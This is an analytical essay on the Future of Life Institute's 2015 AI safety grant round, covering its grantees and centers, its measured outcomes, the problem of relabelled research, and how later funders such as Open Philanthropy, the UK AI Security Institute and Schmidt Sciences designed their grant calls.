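Ouyang's idea was to ask why someone would choose those examples. Suppose the only possible strings have one to six As. If the rule allowed all six strings, the chance of picking those three examples at random, in that order and with repeats allowed, would be 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 1 in 216. If it allowed only the three odd ones, the chance would be 1 in 27. The examples therefore make the odd rule eight times as likely as before, relative to the broader one.

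Grant recipient Long Ouyang was first author on OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which helped lay the groundwork for ChatGPT. The paper's aim is strikingly similar to that of his grant project, but it uses a different method and appeared seven years after the grant. Given his interests, he might have reached OpenAI without the grant.

Ramana Kumar's small project had a more direct connection to the existing safety community. He proposed to build simple software agents that reason about changes to themselves, a problem MIRI was studying. In April 2016 he attended a MIRI workshop on the subject, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the workshops the program funded. By 2023 he was a research scientist at DeepMind, according to the signatory list of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, another FLI open letter. The grant gave him money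 and contacts, so it could have helped him change direction.

FLI's selected publications for the round include none by Fuxin Li or Webb, but the list was only a selection, so their absence does not mean that their projects failed. Li had proposed to predict when an image-recognition network would be wrong, and he continued to work in computer vision. Webb had proposed to find the best path of taxes and subsidies as machines replaced workers. He later wrote *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), on a related question.

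### The Oxford-Cambridge center

The $1.5 million center grant went to the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a joint project of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge. The centre was meant to develop policies for governments and companies well before superhuman AI arrived. The grant was large for its hosts. The Oxford institute raised only £1.4 million in new pledges from all sources in 2016, according to its *Annual Review 2016*.

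The center hired Miles Brundage as a policy researcher and held workshops on AI control and responsible development. At one workshop, participants tried to find weaknesses in their own research agenda and then in global security. Although the grant was for policy, FLI also credits the round with *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a technical paper by Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. It showed how certain learning systems could be interrupted repeatedly without learning to avoid interruption.

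Brundage also helped organize the center's February 2017 workshop on "bad actors" and AI. The Future of Humanity Institute expected participants from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, among others. The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a widely read report by Brundage and colleagues from several institutions. Brundage then spent six years at OpenAI.

The center did not grow into a lasting institution of its own, and Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024. Some of the institute's policy work continues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. That organization began as a research group that Allan Dafoe of Yale and Carrick Flynn set up at the institute in 2016, and it became independent in 2021. FLI's grant helped make Oxford a place where people studied AI policy, but the institute had other donors, so it is unclear how much the grant contributed to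 the later organization.

### The Berkeley center

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI has lasted since it opened in 2016. Open Philanthropy funded its launch with $5,555,550 over five years, about 16 times Russell's FLI grant. The foundation wanted a place where researchers curious about safety could learn about it, and hoped that a center at a major university would make the subject a normal part of AI. Open Philanthropy's staff knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI as Russell. They estimated a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

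The center continued the research FLI had funded, and its first list of collaborators included two other winners from the round, Selman and Wellman. FLI also credits Russell's grant with a graduate course on "Human-Compatible AI" in spring 2016. About 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates took part and kept meeting weekly afterward. The center was still operating in 2025, when Evans listed himself as an affiliate.

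FLI's money could not have paid for a center. Russell also had about $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, and he still did not plan to announce one without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy had talked with him several times about supporting his work, and it began seriously pursuing a Berkeley center after making AI risk a major priority for 2016. The center would probably have opened without the FLI grant, though perhaps with less prior research and fewer students ready to join.

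## How much did the round change the field, and what did later funders do differently?

The round accounted for a large part of the growth in AI safety spending in 2016. There is weaker evidence that it changed the field in more lasting ways, and much of that evidence comes from people who ran the round, funded it or received grants from it.

### Papers and workshops

By the end of 2016, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by grant recipients and 87 workshops that recipients had "organized and/or participated in". The *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) had given a higher figure of 45 publications, perhaps because it included work that was not peer-reviewed.

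Forty-three papers are slightly more than one per award, a respectable start for small grants in their second year. But FLI's publication list covers very different work. It includes MIRI's paper on logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. FLI expected the method to help AI systems reason about systems that might replace them. The list also includes a paper by Aijun Bai and Stuart Russell on a planning program that can look further ahead by treating similar situations as one. This makes the program more capable, and FLI had said it would not fund work to make AI more capable, although the paper may have been a by-product of Russell's safety project.

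At least one paper on the list came out too early for the grants to have contributed much. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon wrote it about proving that software controlling physical machines is correct. They presented it at a conference that opened on January 18, 2016, less than five months after the grants started on September 1. Authors usually submit conference papers months ahead, so most of the research was probably under way before the money arrived.

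The workshop figure is even less informative. The grants paid for only 15 workshops, along with five academic courses, and recipients just took part in most of the others. Active researchers go to several workshops a year whether or not they have a new grant. The figure also doesn't show how many attendees were new to AI safety, which a funder trying to build a field would most want to know.

### The 2017 assessment

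Open Philanthropy published a fuller assessment in April 2017, a year and a half after the projects began. The foundation was not neutral, because it had paid for part of the round and Daniel Dewey, who assessed the projects, had helped FLI run the competition before joining the foundation's staff. These ties make its praise less convincing and its reservations more so. The foundation left most projects unnamed to avoid harming anyone's reputation, so outsiders cannot check its judgments.

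It described several groups of awards, including one to recipients from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good.

| Awards | Open Philanthropy's view of them | Would the work have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow | No view given |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself | Unlikely |
| 6 on policy and strategy | Unlikely to have interested it as a funder | Somewhat likely for at least some |
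| 8 to effective altruists | Perhaps a minor benefit from linking them with the other projects | Somewhat likely for similar projects |
| 2 for rationality training | Likely to be valuable | No view given |

The groups add up to 29 of the 37 awards, so at least eight awards have no description. The number could be higher, because the foundation did not say whether the groups overlap. For example, a grant to an effective altruism group for work on research priorities would fit both the policy row and the row below it.

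Excluding the two training grants, 13 awards, about a third of the total, earned clear praise. The foundation described the work as unlikely to have happened without the round in only nine of these cases. Dewey had fairly low confidence in these judgments because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. A third may still be a good result if a few projects produce most of the benefit, as often happens in research, but it was too early in 2017 to know.

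The foundation looked more closely at the eight or so projects that were probably funded only because of its contribution. Six seemed to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than it expected. It based these judgments on the researchers' first-year reports, and researchers with multi-year projects needed a good report to get their next installment.

### Influence beyond the grants

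Open Philanthropy also thought the round had helped the field indirectly. The best-documented example is a workshop on reliable machine learning that Jacob Steinhardt organized at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of that discipline's main meetings. The round clearly contributed to the workshop, since it helped pay for it and FLI was a co-organizer. The workshop's value is less certain. Open Philanthropy thought it had been beneficial, but Steinhardt was one of the foundation's technical advisers, so that judgment may not have been independent.

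The link to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is looser. An NSF call for research on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves used some language similar to FLI's. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell argued for including that language after an NSF program director, Hector Munoz-Avila, contacted him. Munoz-Avila was prompted partly by FLI's open letter, which came out before FLI's call for proposals. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants played any part. Most of the credit therefore seems to belong to the letter and to Russell, though FLI's call may have supplied some of the wording.

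The foundation also suggested that interest in the round might have contributed to DARPA's program on "explainable" AI, but it had no specific evidence of a connection, and a military agency has obvious reasons of its own to want AI systems that can explain their decisions. The claim that press coverage of AI risk became more accurate and sympathetic is weaker still, because the foundation was unsure both how large the change was and what had caused it.

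The most important claim about the round is that it made AI safety a more legitimate subject for academics, but this effect is hard to separate from that of the conference and the letter. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, saw the January 2015 conference as the turning point for academic attention, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. In its 2016 annual report, FLI credits its open letters, which White House reports on AI cited, with making the topic more mainstream.

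To apply, nearly 300 teams had to work out what they would do about AI safety and write it down, which may have added something that signing a letter could not. Open Philanthropy counted this among the round's benefits. The benefit would apply even to teams that won nothing, as long as the rejection did not put them off the subject.

### Other causes of growth

AI safety had other sources of momentum in these years. Peter (2016), in *The AI Safety Landscape*, a post on his investment blog, wrote that a MIRI talk that year was hard to tell apart from one by a researcher with mainstream ties. He gave much of the credit to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists other events from 2016, including the opening of Russell's Berkeley center, faster safety work at OpenAI and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Paul Christiano, one of that paper's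 six authors, had won an FLI grant, but he was already interested in the subject.

Spending estimates give some idea of how large the round was relative to the field. In 2017 AI Impacts, which had itself won a grant, estimated that organizations working explicitly on the risks of superhuman AI spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and it forecast $10.5 million for 2017. The grants had little to do with the 2015 increase, which came mostly from MIRI's growth and from the first safety researchers in industry.

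Unlike the first doubling, the second, in 2016, appears to have come largely from FLI's grants. The estimates assume that recipients spent 37% of their money that year. For the $5.2 million that went to projects other than Bostrom's center, that is about $1.9 million, or 29% of the field's spending in 2016 and 59% of the year's increase. On the same assumptions, the grants supplied only about 15% of the spending forecast for 2017.

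These shares probably overstate the change. The estimates leave out work by people outside the AI safety community on topics such as verification. A computer scientist who had studied verification for years therefore added nothing to the total in 2014, but any FLI money she spent in 2016 counted as growth, even if her research stayed the same. However, the figures also leave out any safety work that the round inspired but did not fund.

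Later funders soon gave much larger grants. Timelines Wiki records a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019 to open the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and other security risks. That was about eight times the value of all 37 FLI awards. The round probably mattered most in 2016 and 2017, when, according to AI Impacts, most money for technical safety research at universities came through FLI. It is much harder to credit the round with the size of the field today.

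### Relabelling

The verification researcher in this example may have done nothing wrong, but her case illustrates a problem for anyone who funds a new subject. Applicants can pass off research they already planned to do as a response to the funder's call, a practice known as relabelling.

In *An International Request for Proposals*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) anticipated that mainstream researchers might wonder whether to "repackage" their usual research programs as safety proposals. FLI called this "fishing for money" and said it would not fund such proposals, or renew the grant if it funded one by mistake. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had nonetheless become somewhat more concerned that some projects addressed safety only in name, though it did not say how many or which ones.

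Reviewers have trouble detecting relabelling because only the applicant knows what work they would do without the grant. Good researchers usually propose work close to what they have done before, so continuity can be a sign of competence as well as a sign of relabelling. FLI's rules made relabelling harder to detect, since almost any work on reliable software could count as a first step toward long-term safety.

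Annual progress reviews do not help much either. FLI's reviewers could check whether a team was doing what it had proposed, but a team that had relabelled an existing project would pass easily.

Suppose a professor plans to spend two years on verification and could get government money for it. She describes the project in safety terms, wins a safety grant for it, and uses the government money to study faster image search instead. The safety funder has in effect paid for the image search, even though its grant was for verification, because the verification would have happened anyway.

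Grants to researchers from neighboring fields could still be worthwhile even if the first project is existing work relabelled as safety research, but only if the researchers later move on to new problems. They may do so if they meet safety researchers and take on students interested in the subject.

Stefano Ermon of Stanford is an encouraging example of a grantee whose work moved closer to AI safety. His 2015 project was on programs that reason with probabilities, and one of its papers was about the mathematics of hash functions, which seems far from the dangers of advanced AI. Three years later he won a second FLI grant, for research on how machines could learn the values of several people or programs at once. The first grant may have introduced him to the subject, or he may have chosen it because he knew what FLI would fund next.

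### FLI's second round

According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), AI safety had expanded considerably since the first round, with more institutions and more possible funders. But much of the new work dealt with immediate or fairly short-term issues, so FLI limited its second round to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Applicants had to work on AGI directly or explain clearly why their project was a necessary step toward making it safe.

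This made relabelling somewhat harder. FLI also asked each finalist how the proposal fitted into their existing research, which gave reviewers an answer they could question. It kept the rule against fishing for money, the 15% limit on overhead and the emphasis on impact per dollar.

Competition was much tougher in the 2018 round than in 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report*, 181 teams requested $47 million, and FLI had $2 million to give. Ten teams won, or about 6% of applicants, compared with 12% in 2015. FLI made fewer but larger grants, with the median award rising from about $130,000 to about $222,000. The time from the call to the announcement also rose, from 160 days to 217. Open Philanthropy had recommended a longer schedule after the first round, although FLI did not give that as its reason.

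Established academics still won grants after the subject narrowed. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists Peter Stone of the University of Texas and Josh Tenenbaum of MIT among the winners. Ermon and Owain Evans were the only principal investigators to win in both rounds. Evans received $225,000, almost the same amount as in 2015, this time for research on helping people use AI to think through hard problems.

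FLI has since broadened its giving again. Its *2025 grants* include support for HITRECORD, a media company, to make digital content about AI safety for the public.

### Open calls in 2025 and 2026

Other funders now run much larger competitions. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research. The Alignment Project, a coalition of funders led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, backs research on making AI follow human intentions. A government announcement of February 20, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), put the project's funding at more than £27 million for some 60 projects. Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, began with $10 million for 27 projects (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched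 for Foundational Research*, 2025) and opened a larger call in 2026.

FLI referred to its first round when it designed its second. The UK institute and Schmidt Sciences did not cite the 2015 round when they announced their programs. Open Philanthropy welcomed newcomers because it had seen many researchers switch to safety "over the last few years". Similarities between these three funders' programs and FLI's round are therefore not evidence that the round influenced them.

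| Program | Subject | Size of project grants | Help with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2015 | Robust and beneficial AI, including law and economics | $100,000 to $500,000 | Modest equipment |
| FLI, 2018 | Safe and beneficial AGI | $50,000 to $400,000 | Modest equipment and cloud services |
| Technical safety call, 2025 | 21 listed research areas | $50,000 to $5 million | Cloud computing and access to leading models |
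| Alignment Project, 2025 | AI alignment, for researchers from many disciplines | £50,000 to £1 million | Cloud computing and access to models |
| Schmidt Sciences call, 2026 | Understanding and controlling risks from the most advanced AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | Processors, access to models and software engineers |

Later funders differed from FLI most clearly on computing. In 2015 FLI refused to pay for expensive computing facilities, which mattered little to theorists working on paper. Testing large language models can cost far more. Schmidt Sciences said it started its program partly because university researchers lacked resources, and the UK AI Security Institute supports experiments "beyond typical academic reach" through *The Alignment Project*. If a funder now gave professors the median 2015 FLI award and no computing, many would probably avoid experiments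 on leading models.

The larger grants also serve more purposes. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for single projects, a new professor's first laboratory, or an entire research organization. The UK awards average about £450,000, and the institute can assign an expert to discuss a project with the researchers as it progresses.

Funders have become more specific about what they want, though they still welcome outsiders. Open Philanthropy marked its favorite research areas with a star and used a dagger to warn applicants away from others. Such markings would have helped the people who could not tell in 2015 which topics were eligible. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list reflected what its own staff knew best, so a good idea from outside their experience might have been less likely to win funding.

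The UK AI Security Institute funded a wider range of research. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one project in which the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study how rules and incentives could keep AI under control. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They will also examine whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which illustrates how hard it still is to separate work that makes AI safer from work that makes it more capable.

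The UK competition had a low success rate, but it spared most unsuccessful applicants the work of a full application. More than 800 teams applied, and the institute asked 101 for a full application before choosing 60. Only about one applicant in 20 was therefore rejected after writing a full application, compared with about one in eight in FLI's first round. The institute's staff also helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets.

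In its call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences gives priority for its larger grants to projects that are "demonstrably a primary focus" for the people leading them. This should discourage professors from treating a safety grant as a sideline. It does not stop them from relabelling their existing main project as safety work, because that project is already their primary focus. It may also favor people already committed to the subject over curious newcomers, who might do better with a smaller grant.

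Project length has changed much less. FLI allowed up to three years in both rounds. Schmidt Sciences allows one to three, and Open Philanthropy expected most single projects to take six months to two years. Funders also have not settled on how to pay for long projects. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) warns that money for later years is not assured and depends on progress. This resembles the year-by-year arrangement that FLI's recipients found awkward, but Schmidt Sciences will consider paying several years in advance for postdocs and other critical staff if a university can show the need.

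Large open calls have not become regular. The UK institute first promised a second round for summer 2026, but now says on its program page that a similar program that year is unlikely. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance in January 2026. It expected to give more to the subject that year, but it moved staff away from the call to look for important gaps themselves.
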